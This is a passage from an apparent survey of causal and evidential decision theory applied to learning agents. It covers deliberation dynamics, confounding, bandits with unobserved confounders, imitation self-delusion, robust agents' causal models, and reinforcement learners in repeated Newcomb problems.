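An agent that becomes certain it will perform whichever act currently looks best will switch between the boxes forever. Skyrms rules this out because an agent that thinks it may change its mind is not yet certain what it will do. It should therefore adjust its credence in small steps, and in simple models it settles where the payoffs are equal.

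If deliberating doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, Good's theorem suggests that a causal agent should use the information it produces. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), the philosopher James Joyce makes this a requirement. He holds that a choice is fully rational only if the agent makes it in light of all the available information, including what it has learned about its own inclinations. Huttegger also refers readers to Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008) on this point.

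An agent whose deliberation settles on neither box still has to take one. It could let a random device choose, but Reed Richter, a critic of CDT, considered versions in which randomising is penalised, and Skyrms imagines a demon who boils randomisers in oil. Skyrms replies that deliberation is no longer without risk if it may end without a choice. An agent that sees this risk can reasonably take whichever box looks better at the start.

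Which act looks best at the start depends on what the agent expects to do. An agent that starts at x = 0.5 would take B, and one that starts at x = 0.4 would take A, although both face the same boxes and the same demon. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow proposes a revised causal theory whose recommendations do not depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each act.

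Deliberation makes no difference to a causal agent in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the agent believes about the prediction. It might matter a great deal to an evidential agent. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, and Ellery Eells suggested that deliberation would lead such an agent to take both boxes too. Extending the tickle defence, they argued that whatever lets the predictor foresee the choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. The agent knows what those are by the end of deliberation, so the choice itself gives no further evidence about what is in the opaque box.

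Huttegger explains why Skyrms thought this need not happen. Let d be the agent's credence that the box is full given one-boxing, minus its credence given two-boxing. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000d − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing, so two-boxing looks better only when d is below 0.001. Skyrms assumed that d shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent has a large d and moves towards one-boxing. As it becomes more certain, d falls to 0.001, the two acts look equally good, and the agent stops there, almost sure that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts almost certain of two-boxing ends up taking both boxes.

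Huttegger changes one assumption in this model by letting d shrink as deliberation continues, whichever act the agent favours. He argues that an agent can learn about its inclinations without becoming certain what it will do. Nearly all starting points then lead to two-boxing, as Jeffrey and Eells expected. EDT and CDT still disagree about agents that expect not to be fully effective at acting on their deliberation. Whether an evidential agent takes one box therefore depends on how its credences about itself change as it thinks, which the EDT formula does not specify.

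### Choices made in sequence

So far the agent has made a single choice, sometimes after one observation. A learning agent repeatedly chooses and observes, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to that setting. The paper's agent acts for a fixed number of rounds and has an environment model, which gives probabilities for the agent's acts, its observations, and a hidden state that may influence both. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is what the opaque box contains.

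The agent values a policy by adding up the utility of each possible next observation and the value of continuing from there, weighted by the observation's probability. The three theories they define differ in that probability:

- Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act).
- Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act, the policy for all later rounds).
- Causal: P(next observation | history, do(next act)).

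The "do" means that the agent treats its act as an intervention from outside, so the act gives it no evidence about the hidden state. All three agents count their past acts as evidence. The evidential agents also count the act they are about to perform, and the policy-evidential agent also counts what it would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that for CDT it makes no difference whether the agent intervenes on one act or on its whole policy, so they define only one causal version.

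All three act differently in a case where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it stays at home, it may meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. The causal agent sees the doctor, and its policy is to pet any kitten it meets, since petting does not cause the infection. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten, because petting is a sign of infection. The action-evidential agent sees the doctor, because it has not met a kitten yet and so has no new evidence about its health. The policy-evidential agent stays at home, because it reasons that it would leave a kitten alone and is therefore probably healthy.

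Suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, that 90% of infected agents and 10% of healthy ones would pet a kitten, and that a kitten is certain to appear. The policy-evidential agent lowers its credence that it is infected from 50% to 10% by resolving not to pet the kitten.

Planning ahead can also help a causal agent in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. After signing, the agent does better by $1,000 if it takes one box, whatever the opaque box contains. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made her prediction, because signing will cause her to predict one-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent can expect $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000 by signing, compared with $11,000 otherwise. An evidential agent would take one box without the contract, so it would save the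 $300,000.

These agents learn in the sense that they revise their credences about the hidden state as their histories grow, but they do not learn the environment model. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a model that is accurate in every way that matters, because they want to study problems of planning rather than poor modelling.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a result that supports Kosoy's complaint about form. Any environment model can be rewritten so that all the uncertainty in its hidden state becomes ordinary chance in how the environment responds to acts. The new model gives every history of acts and observations the same probability as the old one, so an agent could not use such a history to tell them apart. Both evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now behaves exactly like the action-evidential agent, and in Newcomb's problem it switches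 from taking two boxes to taking one. The hidden mechanism that fills the box as a player reaches for it is an example of this second kind of model. They write that the modeller has to decide what to put in the hidden state, and that a general principle for deciding is still an open question.

### What the agent cannot get by updating

If smoking causes cancer only in people with the gene, a woman who considers only hypotheses K1 and K2 will never reach the truth by updating, however many studies she reads. She could think of a third hypothesis, but neither CDT nor EDT explains how she should come up with one or how much credence to give it. Under both theories, any guarantee that more evidence will lead her to the truth requires realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those she considers.

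Even when the truth is on the list, Good's theorem guarantees an improvement only in expectation by the agent's own prior, as Ahmed and Salow point out. The twin study was worth 1.6 to the woman by her prior, but its value depends on which hypothesis is true. If K2 is true, she has a 70% chance of getting the result that leads her to smoke, and she gains 10 by smoking, so the study is worth 7. If K1 is true, she has a 20% chance of getting that same result, and smoking then leaves her a net 10 worse off, so the study is worth −2 and she would do better on average not to read it. Weighting these values by her prior probabilities of 0.6 for K1 and 0.4 for K2 gives the positive expected value the theorem requires, 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 7 = 1.6.

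A Bayesian can fairly reply that one study is not much evidence. If the woman kept reading new and independent studies of this kind, she would become nearly certain of whichever of K1 and K2 was true. But that requires the two hypotheses to give different probabilities to what she observes. Skyrms shows that an agent that regards its future changes of belief as genuine learning should be certain that its credences will eventually settle, but not that they will settle on the truth. If an agent is unsure whether it faces the predictor or the hidden mechanism, the ratio of its credences in the two never changes, because both hypotheses give the same probabilities to what it observes.

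Settled credences do not ensure good choices either. The gambler who considers one pull at a time never tries the machine that looks worse, so her credences stay settled even if that machine is better. Neither formula specifies whether her options are single pulls or whole policies. Specifying the options is part of setting up the decision problem, and Huttegger remarks that on the standard picture this setup happens before anyone applies the theory.

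## What an agent can learn about causes from its own choices

CDT also takes a causal model as given, and a history of acts and observations does not supply one by itself. Medical researchers face the same problem with records of who took a drug and who recovered, and they address it by running experiments. An agent that keeps making choices seems to be running experiments all the time. If so, it could learn a causal model by acting and observing what follows.

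### Observing an act and setting it

Suppose a runner records each day for 200 days whether she took a supplement in the morning and whether she ran well in the afternoon. On half of those days she has an infection too mild for her to recognise. It slows her down and makes her feel slightly tired, which leads her to take the supplement more often. For the next 200 days she flips a coin to decide whether to take it. The invented counts below show how often she ran well. She can see only the totals, because she can't tell which days she was infected.

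| | Took the supplement | Skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Diary, infected days | 32 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Diary, healthy days | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Diary, total | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Coin, infected days | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Coin, healthy days | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Coin, total | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The supplement raises her chance of running well by ten percentage points, whether she is infected or healthy. It looks harmful in the diary totals, where she ran well on 50% of the days when she took it and 70% of the days when she did not, because she was infected on 80 of the 100 supplement days and only 20 of the others. The coin flip does not depend on whether she is infected, so each group has 50 infected days, and the totals then differ by the correct ten points.

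Statisticians call a hidden common cause like this infection a confounder. It separates two probabilities that are easy to mix up. P(runs well | takes it) describes days on which we observe her taking the supplement. P(runs well | do(takes it)) describes days on which something from outside, such as the coin, sets the act and leaves its usual causes no say. Both average over the hidden state, but with different weights:

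- Observing: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50.
- Intervening: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

The observed figure uses the chance that she is infected given that she takes the supplement, and the other uses her overall chance of being infected. Likewise, the evidential formula uses P(K | A), and the causal formula uses P(K). The two figures agree on the coin days, because taking the supplement on those days is not evidence of infection.

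Randomising therefore gives a causal agent the belief it needs, even if it has never considered the infection. An evidential agent that relied on the diary totals would skip the supplement. Defenders of evidential decision theory would reply, as they do about smoking, that the runner can notice her tiredness and allow for it.

### When something foresees the coin

Experimenting with random choices can mislead an agent if a predictor can foresee them. In the earlier record of 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box was full in 495 of 500 one-box rounds and 5 of 500 two-box rounds. Suppose the agent made each choice by tossing a coin and the predictor could foresee how the coin would land. By the runner's reasoning, the agent should conclude that taking one box causes the million to be in the opaque box, although the problem stipulates that it does not.

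Bob, who met Omega every day, would have reasoned the same way. Kosoy claims more generally that a learner that infers causes from correlations will treat some non-physical dependences as causal, such as the dependence between an act and a prediction of it. Her main evidence is that simple reward learners one-box, even though one might have taken them for causal agents.

She also claims that an agent is not justified in treating its own choices as interventions, which come from outside the system under study. The agent's choice comes from its own program, its past and perhaps its coin, all of which a predictor may have studied. Kosoy argues that if a causal theorist insists that causation is physical, the agent's choice of acts cannot count as an intervention, and it becomes unclear what kind of learning agent would be a CDT agent.

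A causal theorist can reply that the agent ran a bad experiment. A coin works as a randomiser only if nothing that influences the outcome also foresees how the coin will land. If this predictor could not foresee the coin and filled the box in half of the rounds, the agent would find the box full in about 250 of its 500 one-box rounds and about 250 of its 500 two-box rounds. It would correctly conclude that its choice does not affect the contents.

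This is sound advice about experiments, but the agent may be unable to follow it. To know that its coin is a fair randomiser, the agent must already know that nobody foresees how the coin will land, which is the kind of causal belief it was hoping to learn. The experiment's results also apply only to rounds in which the agent uses the coin. If it stops using the coin and takes both boxes because of what it learned, the predictor can foresee that choice, and the opaque box will nearly always be empty. The agent's belief that its choice doesn't physically affect the box is still true, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will find inside.

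Some philosophers would deny that the learner in Kosoy's first case has made a mistake. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, starts from Lewis's account of objective chance, which ties chance to what a rational agent should expect. Lewis allowed exceptions for people with crystal balls, who may know how a coin will land and should then ignore its chance of landing heads. Ned Hall proposed removing these exceptions by saying that the chances are strange in such cases. Price proposes the same for causation. On his view, causation is strange in Newcomb's problem, so the act is no longer evidence for something it does not cause. Part of his definition of causation is that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional credences in the evidential formula.

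On this view, an agent that faces a sufficiently uncanny predictor should take one box, and it may say that its choice brings about the million. In more realistic cases, Price sides with causal theorists and argues that evidential theorists should too. He expects both camps to object that he has only changed what the word "cause" means. The objection also has some force against Kosoy's claim, since Lewis could let the learner use the word as it pleases and still point out that the learner passed up $1,000.

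### An agent that knows what it was about to do

Researchers in causal inference have their own answer to the worry that choices are not interventions. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) accept that hidden factors may influence an agent's choices and show how the agent can benefit from this. They imagine a casino with two slot machines and a law that machines must pay out at least 30% of the time. Unlike the gamblers, the casino knows that which machine a gambler is inclined to play depends on whether she is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. It detects both factors with sensors and sets the win rates accordingly.

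| Hidden situation | Machine she is inclined to play | Win rate there | Win rate on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, no blinking | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. Inspectors who assign players to machines at random find that both pay out 30% of the time, so the casino passes inspection. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than random choice, because they compare the machines' average payouts, which are equal. Their regret keeps growing for as long as they run.

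A gambler can do much better by stopping just before she plays, noting which machine she was about to choose, and asking how often people with that inclination win on each machine. If she was about to play machine 1, she wins 15% of the time by going ahead and 45% by switching. The same holds for machine 2. Her inclination carries information about the hidden situation, which a coin toss throws away. Bareinboim and colleagues recommend choosing the act with the highest expected payout given the agent's own intended act, which they write as

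E(Y with X set to a | the agent was about to choose x).

Here Y is the payout and X is the machine played. The agent can learn these values by sometimes choosing a machine at random after noting its inclination. It can also learn half of them without experimenting, by observing the payouts of ordinary gamblers, who follow their inclinations.

The simulations support this. Ordinary Thompson sampling plays each machine with the probability that it is the better one given the results so far. Over 1,000 plays, averaged across 1,000 repetitions, it had a regret of about 150 wins. A version that also used the agent's inclination had a regret of about 11, and one that used the inclination and started from the ordinary gamblers' win rates had a regret of about 1.

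With another set of win rates, the usual sources of evidence conflict. Gamblers who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 2 win 15%, but under random assignment machine 1 wins 35% of the time and machine 2 wins 37.5%. Neither comparison reveals the best policy, which is again to go against one's inclination. Gamblers inclined towards machine 1 win 60% of the time on machine 2, and those inclined towards machine 2 win 30% of the time on machine 1, for an average of 45%.

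So an agent can accept that its choices have causes, and treat its inclination as evidence and only its final act as an intervention. An evidential agent could use the same method, since the tickle defence requires an agent to note its inclination before acting. Under both theories, the gambler in this casino should switch.

The method requires that the hidden factors influence the final act only through the inclination. Suppose the casino could foresee which machine the gambler would finally play, including any change of mind, and set that machine to pay 15% and the other 45%. Going against her inclination would no longer help. Newcomb's predictor can do this because it predicts the act itself. The casino example therefore answers Kosoy's objection when an agent's choices have ordinary hidden causes, but not when something predicts the outcome of the agent's deliberation.

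### Learning from someone else's acts

The gambler's inclination was evidence about her situation, but an agent can also go wrong by treating its acts as evidence when they are not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens to a learner that imitates an expert. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert will learn that whichever box someone opens contains the prize.

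Now an agent that does not know where the prize is uses the model to choose. The model initially gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks one at random. The agent then adds its pick to the history, as though the expert had made it, and becomes certain that it has found the prize. It would have been equally certain if it had picked the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and say it occurs because the prize's location influenced the expert's choice but not the agent's.

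They repair it by having the agent treat its past acts as interventions. The agent still learns from what it sees in the box, but it infers nothing from the act alone about where the prize was. Its credence that it will find the prize stays at one half, as it should.

A second example shows how far the delusion can spread. There are five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time while the others pay 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in each machine being the best, plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, its credence that machine 3 is the best is

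(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3.

Losing on machine 3 has made the agent more confident in it. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and its credence falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one run with the faulty method, the agent played machine 3 in 19 rounds although machine 1 was the best. In all three runs with the repaired method, it ended up mostly playing machine 1. Three runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the calculation explains the difference. The paper raises the same concern about language models, which learn from text by people who had information the models lack, and then continue from their own text as if such a person had written it.

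The repair uses the "do" of causal inference, but it works only if the agent already knows the causal order, so it is not a clear victory for CDT. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box came first and determined where the prize was, the same calculation would make the agent certain of finding the prize, and it would be right. An agent unsure whether it faces a predictor or a mechanism that fills the box as the agent reaches for it lacks this information. Ortega and colleagues also say that records of the expert alone, however many there are, are not enough in general to train an imitator, and they leave open how to add the necessary assumptions about what the expert knew.

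A commenter in an online discussion of the paper explains the fault without using causal terms. The model learned from data in which the act always matched the location of the prize, but the agent used it where the two are unrelated, so the learned conditional probabilities no longer apply. The correction keeps the probability of each location and the probability of each result given location and act, but makes the act independent of the location. This gives the same numbers as the "do" calculation. The commenter concludes that an evidential agent that knew its situation would not be fooled, so the example does not favour either theory.

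This reading seems right about the dispute between the theories. An agent that opened 100 pairs of boxes itself would find about 50 prizes, and an evidential agent that used those records would correctly expect to find the prize half the time. But the correction requires knowing which probabilities stay the same when the agent takes over from the expert. A causal diagram can supply that knowledge, and so can records of the agent's own acts.

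Ortega and colleagues suggest a way to train on such records when the expert is available. At each step the agent chooses an act, and the expert then reveals what it would have done. The training penalises the agent for giving the expert's act a low probability. The commenter sees nothing specifically causal in this either, because the method just trains the agent on histories like those it will meet when acting alone.

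### What a robust agent must have learned

Good records of an agent's own acts can replace causal beliefs only while the world stays as it was when the agent collected them. Suppose a dial and a furnace are connected, and an agent bets on whether the furnace is hot, winning the same amount for either correct answer. The dial reads high on half of all days. The furnace is hot on 90% of those days and 30% of the rest, or 60% overall. The dial might control the furnace or just show its temperature. The records fit both possibilities, and an agent that only reads the dial can bet optimally without knowing which is true.

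Now someone turns the dial to high by hand. If the dial controls the furnace, the furnace will be hot with probability 0.9, and if the dial only shows the temperature, the probability remains 0.6. We can find out which the agent believes by telling it that someone has turned the dial to high with probability q and otherwise put the furnace out, and then varying q. An agent that believes the dial controls the furnace will bet on "hot" when 0.9q exceeds one half, which happens when q is above 5/9. An agent that believes the dial only shows the temperature will bet on "hot" when 0.6q exceeds one half, which happens when q is above 5/6. If the agent bets well at every q, we can infer the true connection from the value of q at which it switches.

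*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general theorem along these lines. The theorem applies to an agent that can choose well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, without practising in the changed environment. Each change alters a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, for instance by fixing its value, and the set includes random mixtures of such changes. If the agent always chooses optimally, then in almost all cases its choices determine the full causal network of everything that influences its utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent falls short of the best policy by a small amount δ, its choices determine an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to δ and some weak causal links missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal network has enough information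 to choose nearly optimally after such changes.

The "almost all" excludes environments whose probabilities happen to cancel out so that some variable never affects expected utility. The other assumptions matter more:

- The agent knows what has changed. (This makes its task easier, so the theorem also applies to agents that cope without being told.)
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.
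- The agent has to cope with changes to every environmental variable that bears on its utility.
- Its act affects how much utility it gets from the environment, but does not affect the environment itself.

Most practical choices fail the last condition because they change the environment, though the bet on the furnace meets it. Richens and Everitt adopted the condition mainly to simplify their proofs, so they expect their results to extend to acts that change the environment.

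The theorem gives CDT's defenders a reason they had lacked for a learner to have causal beliefs, even though correlations are enough in a stable world. It does not show how to acquire those beliefs. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, and so cannot become robust. No number of readings from the untouched dial and furnace would be enough, because the agent would need to see someone turn the dial or start with an assumption about how dials work.

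*General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. It proves that an agent that cares only about its immediate reward can be optimal without learning how its actions change the state of the environment.

The theorem also bears on whether an agent's choice can count as causing the predictor's guess. Suppose someone may seal the opaque box at noon. If a hidden mechanism fills the box in the afternoon, the seal keeps the money out, and the agent should take both boxes. If a predictor filled it in the morning, the seal makes no difference, and agents that take one box will still find the million. A learner that knew only that "one-boxing makes the money appear" could not predict the seal's effect. To earn well with and without the seal, it would have to distinguish physical influence from prediction. Kosoy's learner therefore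 need not confuse the two forever if its world varies enough.

Even so, such a learner might keep taking one box when it faces a predictor, and the theorem does not determine whether it should. Richens and Everitt evaluate a policy by setting the agent's action to follow it and leaving the environment unchanged. But if a predictor responds to the policy, changing the policy also changes the environment. Their measure of success therefore assumes that choices are interventions, an assumption Kosoy disputes.

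### Agents that predict themselves

Another approach drops the idea of intervention and lets the agent learn about itself the way it learns about everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are whole "universes", which give probabilities for the agent's own acts as well as for its observations. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its hypotheses only when it observes something, but this one also updates them when it acts. It ranks acts by the resulting conditional probabilities, which makes it an action-evidential agent in the sense of Everitt, Leike and Hutter.

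Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the agent is unsure how similar the other player is, and has these credences about what the two of them will do:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
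| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Given its own cooperation, the agent's credence that the other player cooperates is 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Given its own defection, that credence is 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the agent cooperates. If it ignored the evidence from its own act, its credence would be 0.5 either way. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent can behave differently from an ordinary Bayesian agent only if its prior treats its policy and its environment as dependent.

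They argue that such a link is reasonable because similar agents are common. AI systems may be copies of the same model, organisms share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution. A universe in which two players run the same program also has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses favours it. The paper shows that the standard prior of this kind always links the agent to its environment to some degree.

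The two papers differ mainly in where the model came from, so this may not contradict the advice to treat one's own acts as interventions. The imitator at the two boxes went wrong because it mistook its own acts for an expert's. A self-predicting agent can consider both the hypothesis that it always picks the prize and the hypothesis that it does so half the time. The first time it gets a frog, it can rule out the hypothesis that it always picks the prize. With a suitable prior, the agent can therefore learn from its own history whether its acts are evidence of anything.

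Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions approach the truth as its history grows, provided that it gives the true universe some credence from the start. This condition is realizability again, and it is harder to meet than usual because the true universe contains the agent. Suppose two agents each have a list of hypotheses about the other, and each agent's best policy depends on its own list. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's list, adding it may change the second agent's best policy, which may then have to be added to the first agent's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that avoids this loop and includes every computable universe, but the agents that use it are idealised and no one could build them as described.

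Whether these agents support EDT over CDT is less clear. Meulemans and colleagues concede that, like the models Everitt and colleagues rewrote, the agent can be redescribed without changing what it does. Under the new description, it is an ordinary agent that is certain of a single environment, in which its acts cause the results they were evidence for. They reply that this hides the agent's uncertainty, which matters if the agent uses that uncertainty to decide what to explore. But for an agent that only maximises expected reward, "my act is evidence of this" and "my act causes this" lead to the same choices. This is close to Kosoy's view that the old classification of theories blurs once agents have to learn. The paper leaves FDT aside, partly because it is hard to formalise in this setting, so FDT still has no learning agent of its own.

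The convergence theorem does not help with EDT's earlier difficulty, the lack of data on acts that the agent never performs. Suppose that each day an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It correctly expects to get $5 if it takes the $5 note, but it expects to get nothing if it takes the $10 note. It therefore takes the $5 every day, and what it expects to see always happens. Even if the true universe is among its hypotheses, the agent in that universe always takes the $5. Conditioning on taking the $10 therefore rules out the true hypothesis, and the agent's prediction comes from the false hypotheses that remain. Meulemans and colleagues require that the agent give every act some probability, which guarantees that it has a prediction but not that the prediction is correct. To correct it, the agent would have to take the $10 at least once.

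## What trial-and-error learners do in a repeated Newcomb problem

Learners that keep trying every act collect the data they need to correct mistakes of this kind. In her 2019 comment under Finnveden's post, Kosoy wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm (a program that learns from reward by trial and error) will come to take one box in a repeated Newcomb problem "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". She has since limited the claim to virtually any reasonable algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) show that a large family of reinforcement learners cannot converge to one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb problem if they never stop exploring, which seems to contradict Kosoy's claim.

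The two claims are compatible because they concern different predictors. Kosoy's predictor foresees what the agent will do in each round, while the one in the proof foresees only how likely the agent is to do it.

### How a value-based learner chooses

The proof is about value-based learners. A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(A) of the reward of each act A and chooses by comparing the estimates. If every round starts afresh, it only has to move the estimate for the act it has just performed towards the reward it has just received:

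new Q(A) = old Q(A) + α × (reward − old Q(A)).

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has performed A, then Q(A) is the average reward that A has produced. When acts also affect later rounds, methods such as Q-learning and SARSA add an estimate of future reward to the reward just received.

The learner also needs a way to explore. An ε-greedy learner performs the act with the highest estimate, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it picks another act at random. A softmax learner performs each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q(A)/β), where β is the temperature. If its estimates for two acts are 10 and 5, it picks the act with the higher estimate 73% of the time at β = 5 and more than 99% of the time at β = 1. Designers often lower ε or β over time, so that the learner explores less but never stops exploring.

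### A predictor that foresees the act

Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs than Nozick. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 |

If the predictor always foresees the act itself, even when the agent decides by tossing a coin, one-boxing always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5. The learner's estimates approach these values, and as exploration dwindles it takes one box in nearly every round. Even a learner that tries each act once and then sticks with whichever paid more will end up one-boxing, although that strategy can fail badly with slot machines.

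If an imperfect predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing pays 10q on average and two-boxing pays 15 − 10q, so one-boxing pays more whenever q is above 75%. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which results depend on the current situation and the act. The standard guarantees for reinforcement learning therefore apply. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports simulations in which a SARSA learner learned the act with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. Kosoy's claim is sound for predictors of this kind.

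### A predictor that foresees only the probabilities

Suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choices will turn out. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Bell and colleagues think this version is more realistic for computer programs. Someone who has read a program's source code may know the probabilities it uses without knowing which random numbers it will draw.

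They model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes. These have states, acts, rewards and rules for moving between states, as ordinary decision processes do, but the rewards and rules may depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the act it performs.

The box is full with probability p whichever act the agent's random choice produces. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p. The agent one-boxes with probability p and two-boxes otherwise, so its policy as a whole earns

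p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so a learner that compares acts while following a given policy will shift towards two-boxing. But each shift also makes the predictor less likely to fill the box, which lowers the agent's earnings by more than the extra two-boxing adds. If the learner settles on a policy, it ends up earning 5 a round when it could have earned 10.

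Kosoy made a similar distinction in the discussion under Finnveden's post. She told Demski that the agent will converge to two-boxing if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices.

Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, while other drivers cannot tell which. The car may have so few accidents on careful days that careful driving looks well worth the extra travel time. But if a company sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn this and may cut in front of them. Journeys will then take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the gain in safety will disappear. The experiment measured the value of a careful day under a mixed policy, which differs from the value of always driving carefully.

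### Why learners settle only on ratifiable policies

The main theorem uses the philosophical idea of ratifiability. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it might choose has the highest expected reward of any act, given that the agent follows that policy. In the Newcomb problem above, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The learner has to meet two conditions:

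- It is greedy in the limit. The probability that it performs an act whose estimate is at or very near the top approaches 1.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges, each estimate converges to the act's true expected reward under the final policy.

To see why, suppose a learner that met both conditions converged to one-boxing. The predictor would fill the box in nearly every round, so the learner would get 15 on nearly all of the rare occasions when it tried both boxes. Its estimates would approach 15 for two-boxing and 10 for one-boxing. Being greedy, it would then switch to two-boxing, which contradicts the assumption. A learner that has converged to two-boxing has no such reason to switch, because it gets 5 in most rounds and almost always gets nothing when it tries one box.

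The accuracy condition holds for learners that keep a separate estimate for each act in each state and update it by Q-learning or SARSA. They must also try every act infinitely often, use suitable learning rates and face rewards that change continuously with the policy. Continuity is plausible if the predictor runs the agent's program many times and counts how often it one-boxes. Continuity also guarantees that at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists.

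Ratificationists hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects looks best supposing the agent has made that decision. They usually need causal notions to separate a decision from the act that carries it out. Bell and colleagues don't need these notions because their model already distinguishes the policy from the act the agent draws from it. They take no position on whether rationality requires ratifiability.

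If it is one, meeting it can be expensive. Consider a problem with two acts, in which p is the probability of the first:

- First act: −100(p − ½)² + 1.
- Second act: −100(p − ½)².

The first act always yields 1 more than the second, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to perform the first act every time, which yields −24. The best policy mixes the acts almost evenly, with p = 0.505, and yields about 0.5. No value-based learner that meets the two conditions can converge to this best policy.

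A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each choose *a* or *b*, and each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable, and so is always choosing *b*, because choosing *a* gets nothing against an opponent who always chooses *b*. A learner could therefore settle on always choosing *b* and get 1 a round, when always choosing *a* would get 2.

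Researchers in another part of machine learning have found the same gap. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study learners whose policy changes the rewards and dynamics of their environment. They show that, under certain assumptions, repeated retraining converges to a "performatively stable" policy, one that is best in the environment it creates. In a single-state problem, performative stability is the same condition as strong ratifiability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that later work also aimed for stable policies, though these are suboptimal. It seeks an algorithm that finds the best policy instead.

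### Learners that stop exploring, or explore on schedule

A learner that eventually stops exploring can settle on one-boxing. Its estimates need to be accurate only for the acts it keeps performing. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy it converges to must then be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts the policy chooses with positive probability have equal expected reward under that policy. This puts no condition on acts the policy never chooses, so every policy that always performs the same act is weakly ratifiable.

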